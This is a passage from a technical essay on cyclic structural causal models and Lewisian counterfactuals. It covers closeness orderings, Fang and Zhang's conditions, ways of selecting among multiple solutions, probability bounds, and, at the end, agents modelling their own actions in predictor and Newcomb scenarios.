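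- X₁ = 1 if X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0, and X₁ = 0 otherwise
- X₂ = 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 0, and X₂ = 0 otherwise
- X₃ = 1 if X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and X₃ = 0 otherwise

If we set X₁ to 1, X₃ must be 0, because it can be 1 only when X₁ is 0. The equation for X₂ then gives X₂ = 1. The other cases work the same way, and every intervention leaves exactly one solution:

| Intervention | Solution (X₁, X₂, X₃) |
|---|---|
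| None, or any one variable set to 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| X₁←1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| X₂←1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| X₃←1 | (1, 0, 1) |

So setting any variable to 1 makes the next one 1 and the one after that 0.

Suppose that some ordering of worlds by closeness to the actual world, (0, 0, 0), gave these answers. The worlds (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have X₁ = 1, but only (1, 1, 0) is a solution after X₁←1, so it must be closer. By the same reasoning, (1, 0, 1) must be closer than (0, 1, 1) because of X₃←1, and (0, 1, 1) must be closer than (1, 1, 0) because of X₂←1. Since closeness is transitive, (1, 1, 0) would have to be closer than itself, which is impossible, so no such ordering exists.

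Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* that Galles and Pearl measured closeness by counting the interventions needed to turn one world into another. In the ring, all three worlds are one intervention away from (0, 0, 0), so they tie. Both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) would then be closest worlds with X₁ = 1, so it would be false that X₂ would be 1 if X₁ were 1.

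The same problem occurs with two variables if they have more than two values. In the loop X = Y, Y = −X over {−1, 0, 1}, the solution after X←1 is (1, −1), so (1, −1) must be closer than (1, 1). Similarly, Y←1 requires (1, 1) to be closer than (−1, 1), X←−1 requires (−1, 1) to be closer than (−1, −1), and Y←−1 requires (−1, −1) to be closer than (1, −1). These requirements again form a circle, so no closeness ordering fits this model, which is the simplest looped model with unique solutions in this reference.

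### The axiom that Galles and Pearl set aside

Galles and Pearl had claimed that, for recursive models, causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. They argued for this by comparing axioms. They took one of Lewis's axiom systems and showed that causal models satisfy every axiom except one, which they considered irrelevant. It says that at least one of the following holds:

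- if A or B were true, A would be true
- if A or B were true, B would be true
- C would be true if A or B were true exactly when C would be true if A were and C would be true if B were

(Halpern's paper has "or" in place of the last "and", but that version is invalid when the closest A-worlds and B-worlds tie.) Galles and Pearl set this axiom aside because an intervention sets particular variables to definite values, so "A or B" can't be written as an intervention.

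Halpern first objects that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. If causal models satisfied reversibility as well as all of Lewis's axioms, they would be more restrictive than Lewis's theory, because reversibility can fail for closest worlds. Suppose the closest worlds to (0, 0, 0) are (1, 0, 0) and then (1, 1, 1), with all others further away. If X₁ and X₂ were both 1, X₃ would be 1, and if X₁ and X₃ were both 1, X₂ would be 1. But if we suppose only that X₁ is 1, X₂ would be 0.

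Pearl told Halpern that he had meant the restriction to recursive models to apply to Lewis's structures as well. Halpern therefore defined recursive closest-worlds structures and proved that the same formulas are valid in them as in recursive causal models, as long as no "if" clause contains "or". Pearl's claim is correct in that sense, but the comparison of axioms doesn't establish it, because the same comparison applies to all unique-solution models, and the ring shows that the conclusion is false for them.

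An axiom about "A or B" can affect counterfactuals without "or", and the mistake was to assume otherwise. A proof can need the axiom at an intermediate step even if its premises and conclusion are all counterfactuals without "or". Halpern illustrates this with a simpler principle from another axiomatization of closest-worlds logic: if C would be true if A were true, and also if B were true, then C would be true if "A or B" were true.

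Halpern derives a rule for chains of counterfactuals from this principle and the other axioms. Suppose B would be true if A were, and C would be true if B were. Then C would be true if A or B were. In the ring, X₁ = 1 leads to X₂ = 1, which leads to X₃ = 1, which leads to X₂ = 0. Applying the rule twice shows that if at least one variable were 1, X₂ would be 0. Starting the chain at the other two variables shows that X₃ and X₁ would also be 0. So if at least one variable were 1, all three would be 0, which is impossible.

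Halpern also shows that the proof needs the principle about "or". The other axioms can all be stated for ordinary interventions, and the ring satisfies them all, so no proof that uses only those axioms could rule out the ring.

### Cycles of counterfactual dependence

In Lewis's theory of causation, an event B depends counterfactually on an event A if B would have happened if A had, and would not have happened if A had not. In the ring, all three variables are actually 0. X₂ would be 1 if X₁ were 1, X₃ would be 1 if X₂ were 1, and X₁ would be 1 if X₃ were 1. So each variable being 0 depends counterfactually on the previous one being 0, with X₃ counting as the one before X₁.

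Reversibility rules out the shorter version of this, in which two variables depend on each other. Suppose A and B are both 0, A would be 1 if B were 1, and B would be 1 if A were 1. Reversibility then implies that A is 1, which contradicts the assumption that A is 0. Halpern reports that Zhang, Lam and De Clercq showed that reversibility excludes such two-step cycles but not longer ones, and that the ring has a cycle of length three.

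Zhang, Lam and De Clercq conclude that Pearl's logic is either too weak or too strong, because it excludes circles of dependence between two events but allows them among three. If events can't depend on one another in a circle, the logic should exclude both kinds. If they can, it's unclear why it excludes circles of two. In unique-solution models, a closeness ordering excludes circles of any length, because a circle would require some world to be closer than itself.

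### Zhang's two conditions

Models with no solution or several can conflict with Lewis's theory in other ways. To exclude these conflicts, Jiji Zhang proposed requiring that a model have solutions in every context and after every intervention, and that it be *solution-conservative*. Suppose that some solution after an intervention I has Y = y. In a solution-conservative model, every solution after I together with Y←y is also a solution after I alone. The intervention I can be empty, so this also applies to the model before any intervention.

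The lamp model fails both conditions. After W←0 there is no solution, so every claim is vacuously true. On Lewis's theory, this could happen only if there were no worlds with a dark lamp. But after Y←0 the solution is (0, 0, 1), so the closest world where Y is down must be one with a dark lamp.

The lamp isn't solution-conservative because W is already 1 in the only original solution, (1, 1, 1), but W←1 adds (1, 0, 0), which conflicts with centering. Y←1 causes a similar failure by adding (0, 1, 0), in which the lamp is dark.

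Zhang showed that a causal model satisfies the counterparts of the axioms in one of Lewis's systems exactly when it meets the two conditions. The resulting logic is weaker than the logic of unique-solution models, because it allows an intervention to leave several solutions, but stronger than Halpern's logic for general models. Solution-conservativeness guarantees composition, which can fail in general models.

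But as Halpern notes, these conditions don't guarantee a closeness ordering, because every unique-solution model meets them. Suppose the one solution after intervention I has Y = y. It is still a solution when we also set Y to y, and there can't be another. The ring is a unique-solution model, so it is solution-conservative, but we have seen that no ordering fits it.

### Which models have a closeness ordering

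Fang and Zhang (2023), in *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models*, identify exactly which models fit Lewis's theory. They call a model *Lewisian* if some centered closeness ordering makes the same formulas true. A causal model is Lewisian if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **Determinate:** without an intervention, there is at most one solution in each context.
- **Solutions exist:** every intervention leaves at least one solution in each context.
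- **Solution-conservative:** this holds for the model and for every model that results from an intervention on it.
- **Transitive in cycles:** suppose that some solution after one intervention agrees with the values set by a second, some solution after the second agrees with a third, and so on until some solution after the last agrees with the first. Then some solution after the first also agrees with the last.

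The condition on cycles follows from treating closeness as a distance. If a closest A-world is also a B-world, the closest B-world can't be further away than the closest A-world. This applies at every step around a cycle, so all the distances must be equal. If some closest Z-world at the last step is also an A-world, it is as close as the closest A-world, so some closest A-world is a Z-world. In the ring, X₁←1 leads to X₂ = 1, X₂←1 to X₃ = 1, and X₃←1 back to X₁ = 1. Some solution after X₁←1 would then have to have X₃ = 1, but the only solution is (1, 1, 0).

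Fang and Zhang show that the four conditions are sufficient by constructing an ordering. They first rank each solution after X←x at least as close as every other world under consideration where X = x. They then add the comparisons that transitivity requires, and compare the remaining pairs one at a time until the ordering is complete. The four conditions ensure that this process never makes a non-solution one of the closest worlds, and never lets another world tie with the actual one.

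Fang and Zhang also consider models that fit Stalnaker's version of the theory, in which there is always a single closest world. These are exactly the unique-solution models without cycles of counterfactual dependence. Some of them have loops in their equations, because such loops don't always produce cycles of counterfactual dependence.

One example is the ring with values 0, 1 and 2 from the previous section, in which intervening on one variable affects just one other. We can order the worlds around (0, 0, 0) with a score. Each variable with value 1 adds ten points, and each variable with value 0 or 2 that violates its equation adds one. After any intervention, the solution is the lowest-scoring world that has the values we set.

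### Weak centering and a circuit with two states

A model can also be Lewisian when an intervention leaves several solutions. Suppose two relays, Y and Z, are wired so that each stays closed only while the power, W, is on and the other relay is closed. The equations are W = u, Y = W AND Z, and Z = W AND Y, where the context u is 0 or 1. With the power off, the only solution is (0, 0, 0). The intervention W←1 leaves (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), since the relays can hold each other closed or both stay open. The following ordering gives the right answers for every intervention in this context, with the closest worlds first and tied worlds on the same line:

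1. (0, 0, 0)
2. (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)
3. (0, 1, 1)
4. (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1)
5. (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1)

If the power is already on, the same circuit has two solutions without any intervention. The model is then not determinate, so it isn't Lewisian. Suppose both relays are in fact closed. By centering, they would be closed if the power were on. The all-solutions rule makes this counterfactual false, because W←1 also allows (1, 0, 0). An ordering can reproduce this answer only if (1, 0, 0) ties with the actual world for closest, which weak centering permits.

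Fang and Zhang find that a more natural class of models, which includes all the Lewisian ones, obeys only weak centering. It seems arbitrary to allow two solutions after an intervention switches the power on but not when the power is already on. The arabinose model would also not be Lewisian, because it is bistable in one background condition.

The example of the composers also requires weak centering. Lewis's verdict matched the all-solutions rule when we supposed that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. But if we set X to 1, so that they have different nationalities, as they actually do, one of the solutions makes Bizet Italian and Verdi French, so the rule makes it false that Bizet would be French. An ordering can reproduce every answer if all four of the model's solutions tie for closest.

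Weak centering doesn't help with the lamp example. For (1, 0, 0) to count as a closest world after W←1, it would have to tie with the actual world. It would then also be a closest world when there is no intervention, but it isn't a solution of the original equations.

### Whether useful loops fit

In response to the ring, Halpern says that looped models with unique solutions are probably not good models of causality, and that he doesn't know of any interesting real situation they capture. It is also hard to check that a looped model has unique solutions under every intervention. He is more optimistic about general looped models, because several solutions could correspond to several closest worlds. He suspects that the looped models that arise in practice will fit Lewis's framework.

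The two weights joined by springs, which Mooij and colleagues model, count against Halpern's doubt but support his conjecture. Their equations form a loop with one solution under every intervention, and they describe a real system. They also have a natural closeness ordering. Apart from a constant, the energy stored in the springs is proportional to

Q₁² + (Q₂ − Q₁)² + (3 − Q₂)².

Q₁ and Q₂ are the positions of the weights in metres. If we clamp the first weight at 2, the second settles at 2.5 because that position minimises the energy. We can therefore rank worlds by energy, so that the closest world where Q₁ = 2 is the lowest-energy world where Q₁ = 2.

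Some plausible loops have no energy-like quantity that the system minimises. The loop X = Y, Y = −X could describe a game in which the first player wants to match the second player's choice, and the second wants to choose the opposite of the first's. Each can choose 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means sitting out, and each prefers to sit out if the other does. An intervention represents one player's commitment to a choice. If the first player were committed to 1, the second would choose −1. If the second were committed to −1, the first would choose −1 too. These two claims are reasonable, and so are the same claims with the signs reversed, but no closeness ordering can make all four true.

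One could describe the game as a series of moves, and Halpern expects that adding time will often produce a recursive model. But the counterfactuals about commitments would still be true, and no single ordering would explain them. The better conclusion is that the closest-worlds reading works for some looped systems and not others. Anyone using Lewis's logic with a looped model should first check Fang and Zhang's conditions.

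### Giving up closeness or centering

If no ordering fits, we can still say that each intervention selects certain worlds. Halpern leaves open whether those worlds might be "appropriate" in some sense other than closeness. A selection function that returns the solutions after each intervention gives the right answers for the ring, but it doesn't justify inferences that depend on an ordering, such as those about "A or B".

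Barbero also rejects centering. If Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads, Barbero still evaluates "if Alice tossed the coin" using both possible outcomes. He argues that an intervention can't produce the actual world, because it forces the toss, whereas in the actual world the toss had its natural causes. The same reasoning applies to the lamp, since being wired to stay lit is different from being lit because both switches are up. Huber keeps an ordering but thinks that neither form of centering holds for counterfactuals. He therefore treats counterfactual distance as a basic notion rather than defining it by similarity.

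Barbero adds, citing Briggs, that causal models don't satisfy even weak centering. The failure appears when one counterfactual contains another, even in recursive models. In the forest fire model, suppose someone forces the forest to burn. This removes the equation for fire, so the forest would still burn if there were then no lightning and no match. Since the forest actually burned, weak centering implies that it would have burned without lightning or a match. But with the equation in place, it would not have. Halpern's correspondence between recursive models and closest worlds avoids this problem because it covers only counterfactuals that don't contain others.

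Other recent work uses closest worlds instead of interventions. Halpern and Pass define causation using any account of counterfactuals, including Lewis's. Their definition can therefore allow *backtracking*, in which supposing a change to an event also changes its causes. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. On the usual definition, Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking. But if the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't either, his throw counts as a cause. Requiring the context to stay fixed rules out backtracking, so Billy's throw is again not a cause.

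Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues calculate similarity from a state's facts and causal rules. One state is at least as similar to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and changes no fact that the other leaves alone. Supposing something false can therefore change a fact, drop a rule or both. In their video game example, pressing key 3 makes a character jump, but nobody is pressing it. If someone pressed it, the character might jump, but we can't say that the character would jump, because the rule no longer holds in an equally close state. If someone pressed the key and the rule stayed in place, the character would jump.

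They prove that Halpern's definition of causation can be expressed in this framework without interventions. Weak centering holds, but centering fails because a state with the same facts and extra causal rules ties with the actual state for closest.

This approach gives sensible answers about the lamp if we write its three equations as rules. If the lamp were lit, Y would be up, because every closest state matches the actual facts. If the lamp were dark, at least one rule would have to fail, and the closest states include every combination of positions for the two switches. So it is true that the lamp would be dark, but neither "Y would be up" nor "Y would be down" is true. None of the three truth rules could give this combination of answers. But if we also suppose that the rules for the rod and the motor still hold, no state remains, and every claim is vacuously true again.

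## Narrowing several solutions, or keeping them all

When someone wires the lamp to stay lit (W←1), the model has two solutions, (1, 0, 0) with both switches down and (1, 1, 1) with both up. Under the all-solutions rule, neither "Y would be up" nor "Y would be down" is true. Modelers often want a more definite answer and can get one in several ways. Each relies on an assumption that the equations don't contain, and for the lamp these assumptions lead to different answers.

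### Using the actual solution

One could use the fact that both switches are actually up. In an appendix on looped models, Halpern and Pearl evaluate plain statements such as Y = 1 in a complete state, which specifies the endogenous variables as well as the context. But their counterfactuals depend on the context alone, so "Y would be up if the lamp were wired to stay lit" remains false.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation does depend on the actual state. Roughly, X = x is a cause of φ if both are true and we can hold some other variables fixed so that changing X makes φ false, while setting X back to x makes φ true. In looped models, the change has to make φ false in at least one solution, and setting X back has to make φ true in every solution. They consider this the most natural generalization but hadn't tried it on any examples.

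While the lamp is lit, the motor moves Z to match Y, so Y being up should count as a cause of Z being up. If we hold W at 1, setting Y to 0 makes Z = 0, and setting Y back to 1 makes Z = 1, so the definition gives the right answer.

However, their main definition, for models without loops, also requires that setting X back make φ true when we hold only some of the chosen variables fixed, or none of them. The looped version leaves this requirement out. They added it because of a case in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Without the requirement, the looped definition wrongly counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death. But adding it makes the looped definition wrong about the lamp. Y being up no longer counts as a cause of Z being up, because once we stop holding W fixed, Y←1 has a second solution, (0, 1, 0), in which Z is down.

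We could go further than Halpern and Pearl and use the actual state to narrow the solutions. If the actual state still satisfies the equations after an intervention, we select only that state. After W←1, this selects (1, 1, 1), so Y would be up.

This rule always restores centering, the principle that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. If X already equals x, the actual state satisfies the new equation X = x and every equation the intervention leaves unchanged. It is therefore still a solution, and the rule selects it.

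The rule assumes that a system stays where it is unless something forces it to move. Suppose an electrician has to briefly cut the lamp's power to rewire it. While the lamp is dark, the motor moves Z away from Y, and the rod pulls Y after it. If both switches are down when the lamp comes back on, they will stay down. So whether the switches stay up depends on how someone carries out the intervention, which W←1 doesn't specify.

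The rule also doesn't help when the intervention changes a variable's value. In the relay circuit from the previous section, turning on the power allows both relays to stay open or both to be closed. If the power was off, neither solution matches the actual state.

### Equations that return several values

Beckers develops a more general way to preserve what actually happened, but for the *nondeterministic causal models* from the earlier patient example. These models allow several outcomes for a different reason, namely that a single equation can return several values. Suppose now that an illness always kills untreated patients but treated patients may survive. Let X be 1 if the patient is treated and Y be 1 if she survives. The equation for Y returns {0, 1} if X = 1 and {0} if X = 0.

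To evaluate a counterfactual, we first take each equation's actual input values and replace the set of possible outputs for those values with the output that actually occurred. Beckers calls the result the *actualized refinement* of the model. We then intervene and apply the all-solutions rule as usual.

If the patient received treatment and survived, the refined equation returns only Y = 1 when X = 1, so it is true that she would have survived if treated. If she was untreated and died, we learn nothing about what the equation returns when X = 1, so both outcomes of treatment remain possible.

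Beckers proves that centering holds in these models and notes that researchers in causal inference, who call it *consistency*, regard it as fundamental. The proof depends on the absence of loops. If we set a variable to its actual value and solve the refined equations in order, each equation receives its actual inputs and so returns its actual output.

The refinement makes no difference to the lamp, because each of its equations already returns a single value for any inputs. There are still two solutions after W←1, and centering still fails. In the solution (1, 0, 0), Y and Z are each down because the other is. Neither equation receives its actual inputs, so the equations' actual outputs don't rule out this solution.

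Choosing different variables can turn a loop with several solutions into a single equation that allows several values. In the relay circuit, we can replace the two relay variables with a single variable S, whose values are "both open" and "both closed". The equation for S allows both values when the power is on, but only "both open" when it is off. This model has no loop, so Beckers's method applies. Suppose the power is on and the relays are closed. In this model, it is true that the relays would be closed if someone set the power to on, whereas this counterfactual was false in the model with two relay variables. But the new model can't represent someone closing one relay by hand.

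### Past and future coin tosses

Barbero also allows laws with several possible outcomes but doesn't exclude loops. In this framework, an intervention keeps the actual value of every variable that isn't causally downstream of the one we set. Downstream variables can take any combination of values that the laws allow.

This removes some of the extra solutions that loops produce. Suppose the loop X = Y, Y = X is in the state (0, 0), and someone flips an unrelated switch. Under Halpern's definition, X might be 1 afterward, because the loop's other solution also satisfies the equations. Under Barbero's, X and Y stay at 0 because neither is downstream of the switch. But Barbero's definition doesn't help with W←1. W affects Z, and Z affects Y, so both switches are downstream of the lamp and both solutions remain.

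Barbero and Beckers disagree about events that have already happened. If a coin was tossed and landed heads, Beckers accepts that it would have landed heads if tossed. Barbero, who rejects centering, still counts tails as a possible outcome.

Barbero defends this with an example. The Swiss government decides to declare war on Luxembourg if a coin lands tails, and it lands heads. According to Beckers's semantics, if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been no war. Someone who relied on this might conclude that tossing coins is a safe way to decide whether to go to war. Beckers replies to an earlier version of the example, arguing that it confuses a counterfactual about a past toss with a prediction about a future one.

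Beckers's reply seems right, and his framework can answer both questions. The framework also defines truth relative to a context alone, without an actual state. He proves that the refinement makes no difference under this definition, so both results of the toss remain possible. The government should use this definition to plan its next toss, and a historian should use the refined version to ask about the last one.

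There can also be several possibilities because we don't know the actual state. Barbero represents this with a *team*, a set of states compatible with what we know. Suppose there are two unconnected switches, and we know only that exactly one is pressed. If we pressed the left one, the right one might be pressed too, and vice versa. The some-solution form of reversibility would then imply that both might already be pressed, which we know is false. Barbero therefore gives separate complete axiom systems for single states, where this form of reversibility holds, and for teams, where it fails. An earlier version of the paper didn't account for this failure, so its axioms were unsound.

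### Choosing the smallest solution

Some selection rules ignore the actual state. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, apply structural equations to *abstract argumentation*, which studies which arguments to accept when some attack others. Each argument is accepted, rejected or undecided, according to the following equation:

- accepted if all its attackers are rejected
- rejected if at least one attacker is accepted
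- undecided otherwise

If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks them, there are three solutions. We can accept the first and reject the second, do the reverse, or leave both undecided. Liu and colleagues prove that the solutions of these equations are exactly the *complete labellings*, which argumentation theorists already used to describe coherent positions. They define truth in all solutions and truth in at least one, and explain how to restrict the solutions further. The *grounded* rule selects the solution with the smallest set of accepted arguments, which in this example leaves both arguments undecided.

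Choosing the smallest solution is sensible for arguments, because accepting one requires a reason and two arguments that attack each other don't provide one. But the choice is harder to justify for switches. If we treat 1 as "accepted", the smallest solution after W←1 is (1, 0, 0), so switch Y would be down even though it is now up. If we had used 1 for "down" and 0 for "up", the same rule would select the solution with both switches up.

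When variables take only two values, there may also be no smallest solution. In the model of the two composers, setting X to 1 gives them different nationalities and leaves the solutions (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), neither of which is smallest because neither set of 1s contains the other.

A closer translation adds a third value, "unsettled", to each variable. An equation then returns 0 or 1 only if its settled inputs determine the result. We start with every variable unsettled except those we set, and apply the equations until no value changes.

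| Intervention | Lamp W | Switches Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| W←1 | Lit | Both unsettled |
| W←0 | Dark | Both unsettled |
| None | Unsettled | Both unsettled |

The result for W←0 is attractive because, unlike the three truth rules, it makes the lamp dark without saying where the switches would settle.

The last row is a serious problem, though. Without an intervention, (1, 1, 1) is the only solution in which every variable is 0 or 1, but the grounded rule doesn't find it. The rule settles only what follows step by step from values already settled, and in a loop there may be no settled value to start from. It also loses information about how variables are related. After W←1, the switches match in both of the original solutions, but we can't conclude that from knowing only that each is unsettled.

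### Putting probabilities on the solutions

We could give each solution a probability instead of selecting one. Economists have done this for games with several equilibria. *Simultaneous equations models for discrete outcomes* (Chesher and Rosen, 2012) explains that Bjorn and Vuong (1984) and Kooreman (1994) assume each possible outcome occurs with a fixed probability, which they estimate from data. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) allow more complex selection mechanisms.

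For the lamp, let q be the probability of (1, 1, 1) after W←1, so that (1, 0, 0) has probability 1−q. The equations for the switches give no reason to prefer either solution. Giving the solutions equal probabilities sets q to one half, but this value depends on what else is in the model. Suppose we add two dials that have to stay at 0 when switch Y is down and that copy each other when it is up. There is still one solution with Y down, but there are now two with Y up, one for each position of the dials. Equal probabilities would now make Y up with probability two thirds, even though the dials have no effect on the switches.

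The value of q should depend on how the system reaches a solution. In the earlier case where Y starts down and Z starts up, q is the probability that the rod acts before the motor. If both switches are already up and nothing disturbs them, q is 1, so an estimate from one case doesn't apply to the other. Economists face the same problem if they estimate a selection probability from existing markets and then use it to predict the effect of a policy that changes how firms reach an equilibrium.

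Probabilities are easier to justify when they describe a mechanism that does not fully determine its result. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) defends this use of probabilities for models without loops, again arguing that the unobserved variables needed to make a model deterministic can be unrealistic. He says that if a model already includes every relevant cause, the outcomes under different interventions have to be independent.

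Narrowing the solutions can make the probability of a counterfactual more precise. Suppose that 70% of patients recover with treatment and 40% recover without it, and that nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. We want to know the probability that a patient would recover if treated but not if untreated. If the two outcomes are independent, this probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they could be related in any way, it can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

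The lamp's equations contain no probabilities of this kind. Each switch responds deterministically to its inputs, so q isn't the probability of anything a single mechanism does.

A general principle could supply the probabilities instead. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) considers several ways to obtain a single equilibrium, one of which uses *correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over the players' joint choices in which no player, when told their own choice, would gain by switching to another. A game can have many of them, and this method selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out.

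Suppose Y and Z are two players who each get one point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The distribution with the highest entropy gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. This is a correlated equilibrium, because each player expects to match half the time whatever they do. But the players also fail to match half the time, whereas the switches match in both solutions of the lamp model. The entropy rule therefore gives a unique answer here, but it is incompatible with the structural equations.

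### Keeping the set and reporting bounds

We can also keep all the solutions and report the range of probabilities they allow. Suppose a city can open an airport to two airlines, A and B. Each airline is independently in one of three equally likely cases: flying there is unprofitable, profitable only if the other airline stays away, or profitable either way. The context specifies the case for each airline, so there are nine equally likely contexts.

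Opening the airport leaves one solution in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, each airline can profit from the route only without competition, so there are two solutions, one where only A flies and one where only B does.

| Outcome | Contexts where it is the only solution | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither flies | 1 | 1/9 |
| Both fly | 1 | 1/9 |
| Only A flies | 3 | From 3/9 to 4/9 |
| Only B flies | 3 | From 3/9 to 4/9 |

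The two truth rules give these bounds. The lower bound is the probability of the contexts in which a claim holds in all solutions, and the upper bound is the probability of those in which it holds in at least one. Both bounds require every context to have a solution. Otherwise, the lower bound can exceed the upper one, because any claim is vacuously true in all solutions of a context that has none. After W←0, for example, the lower bound for "Y would be up" would be 1 and the upper bound 0.

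Some questions have exact answers even when there are several solutions. The probability that exactly one airline flies is 7/9, because exactly one flies in both solutions in the ninth context. Chesher and Rosen describe how Bresnahan and Reiss used this idea to study market entry, with a model that determined how many firms would enter but not which ones.

Other methods make further assumptions to get a single probability for "only A flies". If the solutions in the ninth context are equally likely, the probability is 7/18, or about 0.39. Another approach, which Chesher and Rosen attribute to Dagenais and Hajivassiliou, uses only contexts with one solution. A flies alone in three of the eight such contexts, so the probability is 0.375. Both numbers are within the bounds, and the equations give no reason to prefer either.

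Economists call a model *incomplete* if it can have several solutions and *incoherent* if it can have none. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) drew this distinction and showed that an incomplete model can still contain enough information to identify the parameters of interest. In the airport example, the probabilities that both airlines fly and that neither does are the same whichever solution occurs in the ninth context. We can therefore use data on these outcomes to learn about the airlines' profits without any assumption about selection. But without such an assumption, we could give only a range for the probability that only A flies, even if we knew the profits exactly.

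Chesher and Rosen compare several assumptions about contexts with no solution. We can treat "no outcome" as a possible observation, allow any outcome, or assume that these contexts never occur in the data. The last assumption is reasonable when we explain data in which there was always an outcome. It is less useful for counterfactuals, because an observed outcome shows only that the context had a solution without the intervention, and the context may have no solution under the intervention.

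In the lamp example, the bounds determine some probabilities exactly but don't restrict others at all. After W←1, the probability that the switches match is 1, but the probability that Y is up could be anything from 0 to 1. Saha and colleagues also warn that a looped model without unique solutions may produce several probability distributions over outcomes.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) also keep the whole set of solutions in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. One can use their models to check, for example, whether an intervention would increase a player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

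They contrast this with *settable systems*, which White and Chalak (2009) proposed in *Settable Systems*, partly because they thought Pearl's framework was less well suited to economics. A settable system splits each variable into a "setting", which affects other variables, and a "response", which other variables determine. As Hammond and colleagues describe it, the model also includes the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many. For the lamp, we would have to say, for instance, where the switches start and whether the rod or the motor acts first.

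### How the answers for the lamp compare

The table applies each procedure to W←1 when both switches are actually up.

| Procedure | What remains after W←1 | "Y would be up" | Centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the actual state if it is still a solution | (1, 1, 1) | True | Holds |
| Beckers's refinement, extended to loops | Both solutions | False | Holds without loops, fails here |
| Barbero's interventions | Both solutions | False | Fails |
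| Select the solution with the smallest set of 1s | (1, 0, 0) | False | Fails |
| Grounded rule with a third value | Lamp lit, switches unsettled | Unsettled | Fails |
| Probability q for (1, 1, 1) | Both solutions, with probabilities | Probability q | Holds here only if q = 1 |
| Bounds | Both solutions | Probability from 0 to 1 | Fails |

Selecting the smallest solution or the highest entropy hides the fact that the model is missing a mechanism. Both rules give the same answer whether the rod or the motor acts first, although the order can determine where the switches end up. A fixed probability also hides this, unless we can say what process the probability describes. The width of bounds, however, shows how much the answer depends on the missing information.

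Selecting the actual state also requires an assumption about the system that isn't in the equations, but we can test it. If the electrician can rewire the lamp without cutting the power, we have good reason to expect the switches to stay up. If not, we need to know how long the lamp is dark and how fast the switches move.

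## Modelling an agent's own action: which loops an intervention removes and which remain

When an agent uses a causal model to choose between options, the model usually includes the agent's own choice as a variable, called the *action node*, A. To evaluate an option a, the agent applies do(A=a) to the model and solves the remaining equations.

A model like this can easily contain a loop. If an accurate predictor tells the agent what it will do and the agent takes this into account, the action depends on the prediction, and the prediction depends on the action because the predictor is accurate. The loop can also arise without an announcement, because an agent that knows about the predictor can infer the likely prediction from what it expects to do, and use that in deciding. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything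 else, so that information about their own actions is evidence about other agents, and vice versa.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) explicitly includes the agent's beliefs in the equation for its action. The equation's inputs include the agent's decision theory and M, the agent's subjective model of the world it belongs to. The output is the option that the theory ranks highest according to M. The loop closes if M in turn depends on what a predictor has said or is likely to say.

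The intervention do(A=a) deletes only the equation for A, so it breaks every loop that passes through A and leaves the others intact. If all of a model's loops pass through A, the intervened model has exactly one solution for each choice of a, because we can solve the remaining equations in order. This follows from the definitions, whatever A stands for.

### When the loop runs through the action

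Let A = 1 if the agent presses a button, and P = 1 if the predictor announces that the agent will. The predictor is accurate, so P = A. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers an agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears, so A = 1−P, and the two equations have no solution. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody could set up this scenario, so the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep the prediction to herself. If the agent instead acts as predicted, there are two solutions, and the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce.

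| The agent's response | Equation for A | Solutions (A, P) without an intervention | After do(A=0) | After do(A=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | A = 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Always presses | A = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Does as predicted | A = P | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Does the opposite | A = 1−P | None | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The last two columns are the same in every row because the rows differ only in the equation that the intervention deletes. The intervention gives a definite answer about each option, even for the contrary agent, but the answers leave out how the agent responds to predictions. After do(A=1), the predictor announces that the contrary agent will press the button, and the agent presses it, though without the intervention it would never do so after hearing that announcement. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents choose their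 pattern of responses and can choose one that benefits them. Each row is a different pattern, so comparing the columns under do(A=a) doesn't evaluate that choice.

The table also assumes that P = A is a structural equation, so that setting the action changes the prediction. This is reasonable if P is the reaction of someone who watches the agent act. It's more doubtful in *Newcomb's problem*, where the agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, say that the decision and the prediction both depend on the agent's predisposition, S, and that neither causes the other. In the simplest case the equations are A = S and P = S, which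 form no loop, and do(A=1) leaves P unchanged.

An agent that evaluates its options this way follows *causal decision theory*, which considers only the effects of the physical act. MacDermott and colleagues note that to measure those effects, an experimenter would have to assign actions at random in a way the predictor could not foresee.

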